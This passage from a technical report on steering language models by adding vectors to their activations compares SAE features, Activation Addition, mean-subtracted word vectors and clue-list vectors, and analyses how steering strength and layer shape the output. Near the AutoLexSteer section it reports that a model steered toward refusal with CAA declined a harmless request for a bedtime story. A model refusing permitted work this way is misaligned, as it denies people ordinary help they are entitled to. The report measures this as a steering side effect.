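| Plug and Play, step size 0.04 | 23.9% | 2.6% | 0.81 |
| Plug and Play, step size 0.06 | 37.7% | 12.3% | 0.41 |
| Plug and Play, step size 0.07 | 40.8% | 18.8% | 0.25 |
| Backpack, unchanged | 7.4% | 0.0% | 0.92 |
| Backpack, strength 2 | 24.3% | 1.5% | 0.90 |
| Backpack, strength 3 | 35.3% | 3.5% | 0.83 |

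The two methods are close when about 24% of their output is on topic. Beyond that, Plug and Play stays on topic more often by repeating the listed words, and its text soon stops resembling human writing. The short lists probably hurt it. Dathathri and colleagues had given it 48 words for science, whereas with a one-word list the gradient can promote only that word. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because the other method needs a Backpack model, and the largest one the team trained had 170 million parameters.

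### Features that respond to a word and features that produce it

In an ordinary transformer, the projection can be misleading. Arad and colleagues measured how often this happens, using SAE features from two open Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They drew 100 random features from every layer, took each feature's top 20 logit-lens tokens as its list ℓ, and computed two scores.

The input score measures whether the feature switches on at the tokens it promotes. The researchers collected 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and noted the token with the highest activation in each. If T is the set of those tokens, the score is the share of them on the list:

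S_in = |T ∩ ℓ| / |T|

The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model produce the listed tokens. The researchers gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and raised the feature by ten times the highest activation of any feature at that point. They then found the listed token that ranked highest in the model's prediction. With r for its rank, p for its probability and |V| for the size of the vocabulary:

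P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

S_out = P(amplified) − P(unchanged)

The rank term has little effect, since a token at rank 1,000 in a vocabulary of 100,000 loses only 1% of its score. After a neutral opening, the probability without steering, P(unchanged), is close to zero for most lists, so one forward pass is enough. The output score is therefore roughly the probability of the highest-ranked listed token under strong steering.

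Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low.

Feature 9508 in layer 8 shows how choosing features by their top tokens can fail. Its top tokens are all spellings of "primary", and it fires on that word, with an input score of 0.82. A search for the keyword "primary" would therefore select it, but its output score is only 0.000005. Amplifying it slightly had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model write "school school school", with an occasional "primary school".

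The likely reason is that the feature represents the word the model has just read. The projection therefore finds that word, but later layers use the feature to predict the next one, which after "primary" is usually "school". Amplifying the feature has much the same effect as inserting the word into the text, and models rarely repeat a word they have just read.

A feature with a high output score can still produce words associated with its top token instead of the token itself. Feature 6820 in layer 18 scores 0.87 on input and 0.22 on output, and its top token is "contact", but steering with it fills the text with "lenses". Because "lenses" is also among the feature's top 20 tokens, it counts as a success under the output score. Other features with high scores on both measures produced "been" when their top token was "have", and "term" when it was "long". To test whether this pattern was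 general, Arad and colleagues measured how often the generated word and the feature's top token occur together in web text, compared with chance. Features with high input scores tended to produce words that often occur with their top token, whatever their output score. Features with only a high output score mostly repeated the top token.

The team then tested whether the output score predicts how well a feature steers the model. They generated 50 short texts per feature and counted the listed tokens in each. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 among those with an output score above 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random did not change the average. Part of the gain comes from favouring late layers, but within those layers alone the filter still raised the average from about 0.8 to the same range.

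That test is partly circular, since the score and the count both use the feature's own 20 tokens. A better test uses AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods. It pairs each concept with an SAE feature, and an LLM judge gives each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

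| Method, on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, rerun with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, a method trained on labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper's headline gain of two to three times compares the first row with the third. The rerun used newly sampled instructions and a different judge model, and these changes alone raised the scores considerably. Compared with the unfiltered rerun, the filter improved scores by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Each concept has only one feature, so dropping a feature also drops its concept from the average. The filtered SAE scores therefore cover only the concepts with good features, while the other methods' scores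 cover all of them. The filter is useful for deciding which features to trust, but the table doesn't show that SAEs match trained methods across all concepts.

### Forty-six economic topics

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, chose features by what activates them and used vocabulary only as a check. They looked for features for 46 finance and economics topics, such as leverage, derivatives and risk aversion, in an SAE with 131,072 features at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. A GPT model wrote short phrases that a financial journalist might use about each topic. The researchers ran the phrases through Gemma and recorded each feature's average activation A on each topic.

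The researchers then scored each pairing of feature and topic by how strongly and how exclusively the feature responds to the topic. Suppose a feature's average activation is 4 on derivatives, 2 on hedging and 0 on the other 44 topics, for an overall mean of 0.13. Subtracting the mean and setting negative values to zero leaves 3.87 for derivatives and 1.87 for hedging, or 67% and 33% of their sum. Multiplying each share by the original activation gives scores of 2.7 and 0.65, so the feature is assigned to derivatives. The researchers dropped features that responded to too many topics, and within each topic they kept the highest-scoring ones until these made up 80% of the total score. This left 7,278 features, or 5.6% of the dictionary.

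To check which features they had assigned to each topic, Chen and colleagues asked the model for "3 finance/economic concepts without explanation" and steered it with each topic's top three features, one at a time. They displayed the most frequent words in the answers as word clouds. Steering toward derivatives produced "option", "call" and "straddle", and steering toward governance produced "board", "succession" and "activist". They report that the vocabulary matched the label for nearly every topic.

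Since the prompt never changed, the differences between the word clouds must come from the features. This is evidence that amplifying these features shifts the model's vocabulary in a direction that fits their labels, which a list of activating texts can't show. But the prompt already asks for financial terms, so the features only had to shift the model from one financial topic to another. The clouds also cover at most 138 of the 7,278 features, and they don't show how many answers contained a word, whether the answers made sense, or which other topics became more common.

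The researchers give no numerical score for the match and judged it by eye, knowing the labels. Geva's students linked 16% of tokens to concepts even when the vectors were random, which suggests how generous such a reading can be. A stricter check would be to give someone the 46 clouds without their labels and count how many they match to the correct label.

Other experiments in the study do not measure which words the model uses. When the model had to choose between a safe and a risky investment, strengthening a risk-aversion feature smoothly raised the probability of the safe one. For 2008, the model had forecast rising Treasury bill rates while professional forecasters expected a fall. Strengthening the feature most associated with quantitative easing reversed the model's forecast. Because the model chose between fixed options, a feature that only made it write more financial words could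 not easily have produced these results.

### A feature whose top words look random

Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and a different landmark. Louapre found the feature, number 21576 in layer 15 of 32, by searching activating texts. Its strongest activations all fall on the last token of "Eiffel", in sentences about sightseeing in Paris. With the feature amplified, the model described itself as a large metal structure when asked who it was. On 400 test instructions, at a steering strength chosen in a sweep, an LLM judge gave the model's answers an average of 1.03 out of 2 for including the Eiffel Tower.

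No token in the feature's logit-lens list is related to the tower. The top tokens include "lump", "stalk", "Vintage", "Bes", "Isa" and a Turkish word ending. Scores range from −0.07, for "resist", to 0.07. A direction unrelated to the unembedding would give a similar list, with small scores of equal size at both ends and no theme.

The feature's direct effect on the logits is too small to explain why the steered model mentions the Eiffel Tower. At the chosen strength of 8.5, the largest increase for any token is 8.5 × 0.07 = 0.6 logits, ignoring the final rescaling. This makes "Vintage" 1.8 times as likely relative to a token the feature doesn't affect. Tokens outside the top ten, including any related to the tower, get a smaller increase. A model asked for business ideas is very unlikely to mention the Eiffel Tower, and less than doubling that probability leaves it tiny. The steering must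 therefore work through the later layers.

Adding a third number to the residual stream in the two-token example shows how a feature can promote a word only through a later layer. The unembedding ignores this number, so the vectors become (0.5, 2, 0) for "wedding" and (2, 0, 0) for "invoice". A feature with direction (0, 0, 1) then scores zero for both tokens under the logit lens. Suppose a later feed-forward layer has a key (0, 0, 1) with the value (0, 1, 0). When a researcher adds the feature at strength 1, the key activates and the layer adds its value to the residual stream, which raises the logit for "wedding" by 2.

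In a real model, many keys and attention heads can read the same direction, and each can combine it with other information, so the same feature can lead to "Paris" in one sentence and "iron" in another. A feature in the middle of the network need not directly promote any particular word, since later layers determine the output.

The Eiffel Tower is also hard to find by keyword because Llama splits its name into "E", "iff" and "el". Even a late feature that made the model write the name would show up in a projection as "E", which few people would put on a word list. Some features that respond clearly to a topic also have unclear word lists. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine all positions of a text together over many steps. They picked SAE features that respond differently to sports and business news, and judged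 the features coherent from their top tokens, but some of the lists look incoherent. In one small model, the top sports feature promotes "midfield", "winger" and "Trafford". The third-ranked sports feature, which separates the two kinds of news almost as well, promotes "dyl", "anooga", "rongh", "ickets" and "Sorceress". In the larger models, the final tokens take shape abruptly in late layers, and Zhou and colleagues argue that features before that point carry meaning without determining specific words.

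It therefore makes sense to test features whose top tokens match a word list, but not to discard a feature just because it has no match. Searching by projection also favours late-layer features, which are closest to producing particular words. The output score has the same bias because it uses the feature's own top tokens as the target. For the Eiffel Tower feature, it would measure whether "lump" and "stalk" become more likely, and would probably be near zero. Some middle-layer features that score low on both of Arad's measures may still steer well.

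A researcher can avoid this by amplifying the feature and checking whether words from the concept's list, rather than the feature's own, appear in the next few sentences. Doing this for a whole dictionary is slow. Arad and colleagues report six seconds per feature for a single forward pass, so 131,072 features would take nine days on one graphics processor, and generating whole sentences would take longer. A more practical method is to shortlist features by the texts that activate them, as Louapre did to arrive at 19 candidates, and then steer with each. The Jacobian lens would give better token lists for middle layers, but its basic version has no entry for "Eiffel" in Llama either.

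## Steering vectors made from prompts that contain concept words

The Jacobian lens and sparse autoencoders both need a lot of computation before they can be used for steering. Deriving steering vectors from the model's activations on text about the concept takes less computation. These activations also reflect features unrelated to the concept, such as the text's length and grammar, so methods of this kind subtract the activations for some other text. The choice of that text largely determines what the vector does.

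### Activation Addition

Turner and colleagues use a pair of prompts, one with the concept and one without it. For weddings, the first is "weddings" and the second is a blank space. Their algorithm, Activation Addition, has five steps:

1. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream just before a chosen layer, at every token position.
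3. Subtract the second recording from the first, position by position.
4. Multiply the result by a coefficient c, which is the steering strength.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt up to the chosen layer, add the result to the first few positions, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

With h⁺ and h⁻ for the two recordings, the activation at position i becomes

h_i + c(h⁺_i − h⁻_i)

The subtraction gives one vector for each token of the prompts. "Weddings" after a space is a single token, so its vector changes the activation at only one position in the user's prompt. In "I went up to my friend and said", that position is "I". The model predicts the first new token from "said", seven tokens later, and the wedding signal reaches it only because attention blocks copy information forward from "I". Turner and colleagues added the vector at the front of the prompt. They found that adding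 it at later positions steers more strongly, but that changing the last position reliably breaks the syntax.

The wording of the pair matters a lot. With "Love" and a blank as the pair, GPT-2-XL still continued "I hate you because" with insults, but with "Love" and "Hate", it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A run of spaces worked best as a neutral second prompt, and GPT-2's end-of-text marker worked notably badly. Capitalization and spacing matter too, because "Weddings" with a capital and no space before it splits into "W", "edd" and "ings".

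### What the wedding vector did

In the first test, Turner and colleagues sampled 300,000 documents from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, so that half contained at least one of the nine wedding words. They split the documents into sentences and measured GPT-2-XL's perplexity on them with and without the wedding vector at layer 16 and coefficient 1. They also tried putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence.

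| Perplexity relative to the unmodified model | Wedding-related sentences | Unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding vector | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| The word "weddings" in front | 0.890 | 1.132 |

A ratio of 0.875 means that the model gave the actual next token about 14% more probability on average. The vector and the word helped about equally on wedding text. On other text, putting the word in front made the model's predictions clearly worse, while the vector left them almost unchanged. So the vector doesn't act exactly like an extra word in the prompt.

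Turner and colleagues then measured how steering changed the probabilities of individual tokens in 500 of the documents. Where "bride" occurs, the steered model gave it about five times its usual probability. The probability of "wedding" almost tripled. "Dress" and "dating", which are not among the nine words, became about 80% more likely. The vector also promotes "OG" and "08", and the researchers suspect that GPT-2 stores these in directions that overlap with the wedding ones. The tokens whose probability fell most had no common theme, and none fell by more than 30%.

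Even after a fivefold increase, the probability of a typical occurrence of "bride" is well under 1%. The second test therefore measured whether the model would mention weddings in its own writing. The researchers added the vector at one layer at a time and counted the completions that contained a word from the list. The vector already worked at the first layer and worked best at layer 6 of 48, where over 90% of completions contained a listed word, as noted above. The effect declined in later layers.

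The 90% probably depends on the opening. The sweep's settings list only one, "I went up to my friend and said", with 200 completions of 40 tokens at each layer. Turner and colleagues originally chose it to give GPT-2 an opportunity to mention weddings. In another experiment, they used six openings and added only the first n of the vector's 1,600 numbers. Wedding words generally increased smoothly with n, but they appeared at a lower n after the friend opening than after the other five. Oddly, after the friend opening, the first 1,120 numbers produced more wedding words than all 1,600. The sampling rule may also matter. At each step, the model sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 30% of the probability, so a wedding word that entered that group could go from almost never appearing to appearing often.

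### Controls

Turner and colleagues tested whether any large disturbance would change the text by replacing an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at layer 20 with random vectors of the same length. At coefficient 1, the random vectors shifted the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did, but the completions looked unchanged. The vector's direction therefore matters more than its size. The anger vector needed a coefficient of 10 to produce angry text, which made it nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to, and GPT-2-XL still wrote mostly intact sentences.

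The researchers also tested how much of the anger came from the word itself. They took the difference between the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added it at layer 20. This had almost no effect. A difference recorded just before layer 2 made some completions angry and others friendly. So most of the steering effect comes from what the early and middle layers compute from the word.

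These controls concern a single hand-picked pair, and some pairs failed. The vector from "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" minus "The Eiffel Tower is in France" made GPT-2-XL direct the tower's visitors to the Vatican, but Llama-1-13B still directed them to Paris. The anger vector also failed on Llama-1-13B. A vector made from a prompt about following the word "goose" with a scream turned GPT-2-XL's text into nonsense. The published examples are also the most striking of three completions for each pair, so they are better evidence of what the method can do than of what it usually does.

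### Other topics, facts and tone

To see whether the method works beyond weddings, Turner and colleagues made a vector from a single token for each of several general topics. They gave the model the opening "Did you know that" and generated 100 completions with each vector at coefficient 2, plus 100 without steering. GPT-3.5 then judged whether each completion was related to the topic. The share of related completions rose by 5 to 20 percentage points on every topic except "art", where it didn't rise.

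With 100 completions per condition and about a tenth of the texts on topic, chance alone would move the difference between two conditions by about four points, so the smallest gains and the failure on art could be noise. In the ICLR 2025 version, Turner and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 completions per condition and a newer judge, GPT-4o-mini, and found gains of 5 to 25 points on all topics. These gains are still much smaller than the rise from 2% to 90% in the wedding experiment. The two tests differ in opening, strength and topic as well as scoring method, so the gap can't be attributed to word-count scoring alone.

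The researchers also checked whether steering toward weddings damaged the model's knowledge of unrelated facts. They had the model supply the last word of 29,774 sentences based on ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. For example, "A salad spinner is used to remove" should end with "water". They measured how often the right word was among the model's top K predictions, for a range of values of K, and the results were nearly the same with and without the wedding vector. This test measures recall of single words, and the researchers say they didn't examine reasoning.

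The method changes tone less effectively than first reported. In 2024, Turner and colleagues reported that the "Love" minus "Hate" vector beat all earlier methods at reducing toxic text and at turning negative film reviews positive. They withdrew both claims in the conference version after comparing the vector with stronger methods. On one set of prompts, the vector reduced toxicity by 20%, compared with 29% for the best competing method. On posts from the forum /pol/, it reduced toxicity by 6%, compared with 37%, while perplexity rose from 19 to 48. With the vector, the model continued positive reviews negatively 40% of the time, compared with 21% without steering, 27% with an instruction in the prompt and 47% with the best competing method.

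### Subtracting the average word

A steering vector made from a single pair of prompts also captures incidental differences between them. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes it, reduces this problem by averaging over many pairs. It takes the difference in activations at the last token of each pair, averages these differences, and adds the result at every position while the model generates text. However, someone has to write the pairs for each concept.

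Many researchers now use a shortcut from Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, needed vectors for 50 random words to test whether Claude models can report on concepts planted in their activations. The recipe uses one prompt per word, "Tell me about {word}", and records the activation on the last token before the model's reply. It then subtracts the average activation for the same prompt with other words:

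v_w = h(w) − (h(b_1) + h(b_2) + … + h(b_n)) / n

Here b_1 to b_n are the baseline words. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) explains the subtraction by treating each activation as the sum of a part that all words share and a part specific to the word. The shared part is large and would dominate without the subtraction.

The two-token model from earlier in the report illustrates the harm the shared part can do. The unembedding vector is (0.5, 2) for "wedding" and (2, 0) for "invoice". At h = (1, 0), the model gives "wedding" a probability of 18%. Suppose the prompt about weddings produces the activation (6, 1), and two baseline prompts produce (6, 0.2) and (6, −0.2). The shared part is the 6 in the first coordinate, and the baseline average is (6, 0).

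- Adding the raw activation (6, 1) changes h to (7, 1). The logits become 5.5 for "wedding" and 14 for "invoice", and the probability of "wedding" falls to 0.02%.
- Shrinking the raw activation to length 1 before adding it gives a probability of 7%, which is still lower than without steering.
- Subtracting the average first leaves (0, 1). Adding that raises "wedding" to 62%.

Steering with the raw activation mostly pushes the model along the direction that all such prompts share, which in this example happens to favour "invoice".

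A baseline of 100 words works better than a baseline of one because each baseline word also has a specific part. With "taxes" as the only baseline, the vector would point toward weddings and equally away from taxes, whereas with 100 baseline words, each contributes only a hundredth of its specific part. In Activation Addition, using a space as the second prompt removes some of the shared part, while using "Hate" also pushes the model away from a chosen opposite.

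Researchers differ in where they read the activation and how they scale the vector. Wybitul and colleagues average over 100 words ranging from "gondola" to "knowledge". They read the activation on the word itself, because in early layers information about a word has not yet spread to later tokens. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) also reads the activation on the noun, and scales each vector to length 1 for every model except Gemma 3, whose activations are very large. *Steering Awareness* (2025) uses 152 neutral words, reads the activation on the last token of the prompt, and does not rescale the vectors.

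*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applies the recipe to 500 concepts in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, using 100 baseline words, and the resulting vectors have an average natural length of 4,664. A steering strength of 4 therefore adds a vector about 18,700 units long, whereas with vectors scaled to length 1 it adds one of length 4, so strengths from different papers can't be compared without knowing the scaling. The vectors' average cosine similarity is 0.03, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In the example above, the raw activations for "weddings" and the second baseline word have a similarity of 0.98, so a successful subtraction should produce a low average like this.

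A vector can still fail for a particular word. With the vector for "Silk", Gemma 3 wrote a sample reply with no visible trace of silk. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made vectors for 58 concepts in the open model Qwen3-8B, using 64 pairs of contrasting passages per concept. They added the vectors at layer 12, where a sweep had shown the most effective and coherent steering. They left out the xylophone vector because it didn't make the model talk about xylophones, and they don't explain why it failed. Researchers therefore have to test each new word's vector before relying on it.

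### Clue lists that leave out the word

Subtracting the average word vector removes what all words share, but not what "bank" shares with "treasury", "loan" and "fund", so a vector for "bank" still steers the model partly toward finance in general. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for isolating what is specific to each word. It uses a prompt format called Hangman, after the word-guessing game, in which the model gets a list of clues and has to guess a word that never appears in the prompt.

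To steer from "treasury" to "bank", the positive prompt lists "money, finance, teller, account" and the negative prompt lists "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The first two clues in each list fit both words, while the last two, the diagnostic clues, fit only one. Subtracting the negative prompt's activation on the final token from the positive prompt's cancels most of the contribution of money and finance and leaves the difference between a bank and a treasury. The steering vector is the average of this difference over many pairs of lists.

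The pipeline runs without anyone writing prompts. Wang and colleagues chose 15 common English nouns as targets, from "bank" and "clinic" to "guilt" and "luck". For each one, a program collects neighbouring words from WordNet, a database that links word senses to one another. GPT-4o keeps the words that a guesser might confuse with the target but that don't mean the same thing. It then writes 500 pairs of clue lists for each combination of target and source word, with two or three shared clues and four or five diagnostic ones on each side. Four filters follow:

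1. A rule-based check drops a pair if a clue is one of the two words, a variant of it or a near-synonym, if a clue is as vague as "thing" or "place", or if the lists differ in length by more than two tokens.
2. GPT-4o answers six yes-or-no questions about each pair, such as whether the shared clues fit both words. A pair stays only if three separate runs all approve it.
3. A simple classifier tries to tell positive from negative lists using only the steered model's activations. Pairs drop out if it scores below 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
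4. A final check merges pairs whose positive lists are nearly the same.

About 130 of the 500 pairs remain after filtering. To see which filters matter, Wang and colleagues removed one at a time and scored the steering from 0 to 2. In sentences that already suggest the target, the score was 1.28 with all four filters. It fell to 0.84 without the classifier, 1.11 without GPT-4o's check and 1.18 without the rules, and barely changed without the merging. The classifier is the only filter that uses the internal states of the model being steered. Clues that seem clear to a reader or to GPT-4o apparently don't help much if the steered model doesn't represent the two lists differently.

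### What the clue vectors changed

The main test used 2,250 unfinished sentences. For every target, 50 suggest the target word, 50 suggest the source word, and 50 suggest neither. For example, "The government moved public reserves to the" suggests "treasury", and the vector should make the model write "bank" instead. GPT-4o scored each continuation from 0 (no shift toward the target) to 2 (a clear shift in meaning, in fluent text). The researchers also measured how much steering raised the perplexity of the continuation.

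They compared the clue vectors with a simpler vector, the difference between the two words' input embeddings, scaled to the same length. The table gives the average scores on Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives the lowest and highest average rise in perplexity across sentence types.

| Vector | Sentence suggests target | Suggests a source word | Suggests a held-out source word | Unrelated | Rise in perplexity |
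|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clue lists, one source word | 1.28 | 0.66 | not tested | 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.19 |
| Clue lists, five source words | 1.46 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 to 0.29 |
| Embeddings, one source word | 0.43 | 0.21 | not tested | 0.24 | 1.42 to 2.17 |
| Embeddings, five source words | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 1.57 to 2.35 |

The sentences that suggest a source word are the real test of steering. On these, the clue vectors built from one source word score 0.66 on average, less than a partial shift, and none of the 15 targets reached 1. The higher score of 1.28 is hard to interpret because it comes from sentences that already lead to the target word. Wang and colleagues kept only sentences for which a model produced the intended word in at least three of five samples, and they report no score for the unsteered model on these tests.

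The embedding vectors are a weak baseline, since Turner and colleagues had already found that differences between embeddings have almost no effect when added in the middle of the network. A comparison with the "Tell me about" method would better show whether the clue lists are worth the extra effort, but the study doesn't include one for words. Given the sentence about public reserves, the model steered with an embedding vector moved them to the "bank of the river, away from the rising flood", using the right word with the wrong meaning. With the clue vector, it wrote "bank for safekeeping".

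A vector built from one source word works mainly on that word. The treasury vector turns "treasury" into "bank" but turns "lender" into some other financial word. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged the vectors from five source words. Any two of these vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to 0.4. If it is 0.35 for every pair, a sixth vector with the same similarity to each of the five has a similarity of 0.51 to their average. The average should therefore also work on source words outside the five, and it did to some extent, with a score of 0.59. "Remorse" became "guilt", for instance.

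Qwen 2.5 7B, the other model in the study, gave similar results, with 1.18 in sentences that suggest the target and 0.61 in sentences that suggest the source. On both models, concrete words such as "clinic" and "bank" did better than abstract ones such as "ambiguity" and "luck".

The clue vector's low scores on unrelated sentences reflect its aim, which is to replace one word with a close neighbour and otherwise do nothing, whereas Turner and colleagues' wedding vector was meant to bring up weddings anywhere. Subtracting the shared clues removes much of what would steer an unrelated sentence toward finance. Making a model talk about banking whatever the prompt would require a different vector.

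Wang and colleagues also tried the format on behaviour, with "refusal" and "honest" as targets. They picked the source words by hand, such as "comply" and "sycophantic", and switched off the check for near-synonyms because it removed useful clues such as "truthful". On harmful requests, the judge's refusal score rose from 0.46 to 1.66, compared with 1.36 for CAA. On harmless requests it rose from 0.08 to 0.28, compared with 0.58 for CAA. In one case, the model steered with CAA declined to write a bedtime story about a friendly dragon. The clues for refusal include "sorry", "cannot" and "decline", so the vector may partly capture the vocabulary of refusing.

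GPT-4o wrote the clues, checked them, wrote the test sentences and judged the results, so a bias in that model could affect every stage. Its judgments did match the majority of three human annotators on 87% of 200 texts, after the researchers reduced the scores to success or failure. Agreement was lowest for abstract words, where the annotators also disagreed most with one another. The method needs a resource like WordNet, which limits it to well-documented languages. The researchers call the results on behaviour preliminary.

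## How strength and layer shape the result

Steering with a vector requires choosing a layer to add it at and a strength to multiply it by. In most experiments, low strengths have no visible effect, higher ones bring the concept into the text, and still higher ones make the model repeat a few words or write nonsense, often with the concept fading as well.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three small open models toward 150 concepts on 50 prompts. They used 45 strengths with one type of vector and 18 with another, which produced 1.4 million texts. GPT-5-nano labelled each text as understeered if the concept was missing, oversteered if it no longer answered the prompt coherently, and successful if it included the concept and answered coherently. As strength rose, understeered texts became steadily rarer and oversteered ones more common. The share of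 successes rose and then fell, and it was low at every strength.

The useful range also depends on the prompt. When Louapre asked the Eiffel Tower Llama who it was, the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no clear effect at 8, except perhaps a hint of French food and culture, and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

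### Scaling strength to the activations

The effect of a given steering strength depends on the length, or norm, of the activation vectors. Louapre measured this norm at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that it is typically about equal to the layer's number. A steering vector of length 1 scaled by a strength of 8.5 is therefore almost three times as long as a typical activation at layer 3, a little over half as long at layer 15, and less than a third as long at layer 27.

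The ratio of the steering vector's length to the activation's length matters because each layer rescales the residual stream before reading it, which removes most of the information about its length but keeps its direction. If the steering vector is at right angles to the activation, adding a vector half as long as the activation turns the activation by 27 degrees, one of equal length turns it by 45, and one three times as long turns it by 72. In the last case, later layers receive mostly the steering vector and little of the prompt.

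Louapre therefore searched only strengths between zero and the typical norm. Anthropic had reported using 5 to 10 times a feature's highest natural activation. The Eiffel Tower feature's highest activation was 4.77, so that range would mean strengths of about 24 to 48. At strengths above 20, Llama almost always wrote gibberish. Louapre doesn't know why Claude 3 Sonnet stayed coherent under much stronger steering.

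### The Eiffel Tower sweep

To find the best strength, Louapre ran 50 prompts at each setting. An LLM judge gave each answer the three AxBench ratings, which cover how well it included the Eiffel Tower, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. Below a strength of 5, the steered model behaved like the original. Between 5 and 10, it mentioned the tower more often, but the other two ratings fell abruptly, with a threshold at about 7 to 9. Above 10, the model wrote "E E E E E", repeating Llama's first token for "Eiffel", and the tower rating dropped again.

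Louapre combined the three ratings using their harmonic mean, as AxBench does, and it peaked at a steering strength of 8.5. A plain average would have favored no steering, because the unsteered model's ratings of about 0, 2 and 2 average 1.33, while the ratings at 8.5 were roughly 0.75, 1.5 and 1.0, which average 1.08. The harmonic mean curve was very noisy, partly because the harmonic mean of three such ratings can take only five values.

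The final test used 400 new prompts and answers of up to 512 tokens. For comparison, Louapre gave the unsteered model a system prompt requiring a recognisable reference to the Eiffel Tower in every answer. The prompted model had an average harmonic mean of 1.67, and the steered model had 0.44. Steering lowered fluency to 0.78, compared with 1.55 for the prompted model, and lowered instruction following to 1.35. About 27% of the three-word sequences in the steered answers were repeats.

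The average of 0.44 combines good answers with failures. Any answer without a zero rating has a harmonic mean of at least 1, so at least 56% of the steered answers received at least one zero. Prompting isn't ideal either, since Louapre found that the prompted model mentions the tower as if only to meet a requirement.

### Clamping, repetition penalties and more features

Louapre then tried several ways to improve on plain addition, starting with clamping, which sets the feature to a fixed level whatever its level was before. Suppose the feature is already at 4 because the model has just written "Eiffel". Adding 8.5 raises it to 12.5, in the range where Llama repeats itself, while clamping holds it at 8.5. If another part of the model has pushed the feature down to −3, adding 8.5 raises it only to 5.5, while clamping still sets it to 8.5.

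Clamping increased mentions of the tower without harming the other ratings. Anthropic also clamped the feature in Golden Gate Claude, but AxBench found clamping less effective than adding on Gemma models. Louapre suspects, but didn't test, that clamping counteracts features that suppress the tower. This would fit answers like "I'm the Eiffel Tower. No, actually I'm not".

The second change was to the sampling. Louapre lowered the temperature, which makes the model favour likely tokens more, and added a penalty that reduces the logit of any token the model has already written. Both are meant to prevent the loops that cause most of the loss in fluency. Fluency improved, and the tower appeared as often as before. AxBench omits such a penalty because ordinary users seldom set one.

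Finally, Louapre steered with several features at once, drawing on the eight of the 19 candidates that were in layers 11 to 23. He used an automatic search to find the best combination of strengths, first for two features and then for all eight. Fluency and instruction following improved, mentions of the tower fell slightly, and the harmonic mean barely rose. The features may be redundant, since those in layers 15 and 19 respond to many of the same texts. The search may also have missed the best combination because its target was so noisy.

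### How strength moves each token's probability

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out mathematically what should happen to each token as steering strength rises. Their simplified model has no layers between the steering and the output, and it has learned its training data perfectly. Each concept is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts. They acknowledge that real concepts rarely work like this.

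The steering vector is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Each token z then has a score M(z), which measures how much more likely the token is in texts with the concept:

M(z) = average of log p(z) with the concept − average of log p(z) without it

Steering at strength α multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM(z)) and rescales the results to add up to one:

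p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / (p(1) e^(αM(1)) + p(2) e^(αM(2)) + …)

In an example vocabulary of three tokens, "the" has a probability of 90% and a score of 0, "marriage" has a probability of 8% and a score of 2, and "bride" has a probability of 2% and a score of 3.

| Strength | "the" | "marriage" | "bride" | Both wedding words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| 1 | 48% | 31% | 21% | 52% |
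| 2 | 7% | 33% | 61% | 93% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 17% | 83% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 0% | 3% | 97% | 100% |

The probability of "marriage" rises, peaks at a steering strength of 1.5 and then falls, even though it is a wedding word. A token gains probability only while its score is above the average score, weighted by the current probabilities. Steering keeps raising that average, and once it passes 2, the score of "marriage", the word starts losing probability to "bride". Only the token with the highest score keeps rising as strength increases. In the researchers' model, tokens outside the concept always peak before tokens inside it, so there is a range of strengths where unrelated words have faded but several concept words are still likely. The strength at which each token peaks depends on the text so far, which is one reason no single strength suits every prompt.

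As steering strength increases, the concept's total probability rises along an S-shaped curve, but the output loses its variety. At strength 5, the example model would write "bride" 97% of the time, whatever it had just written.

Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. For small strengths, the average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) rises by

½ α² × variance of M

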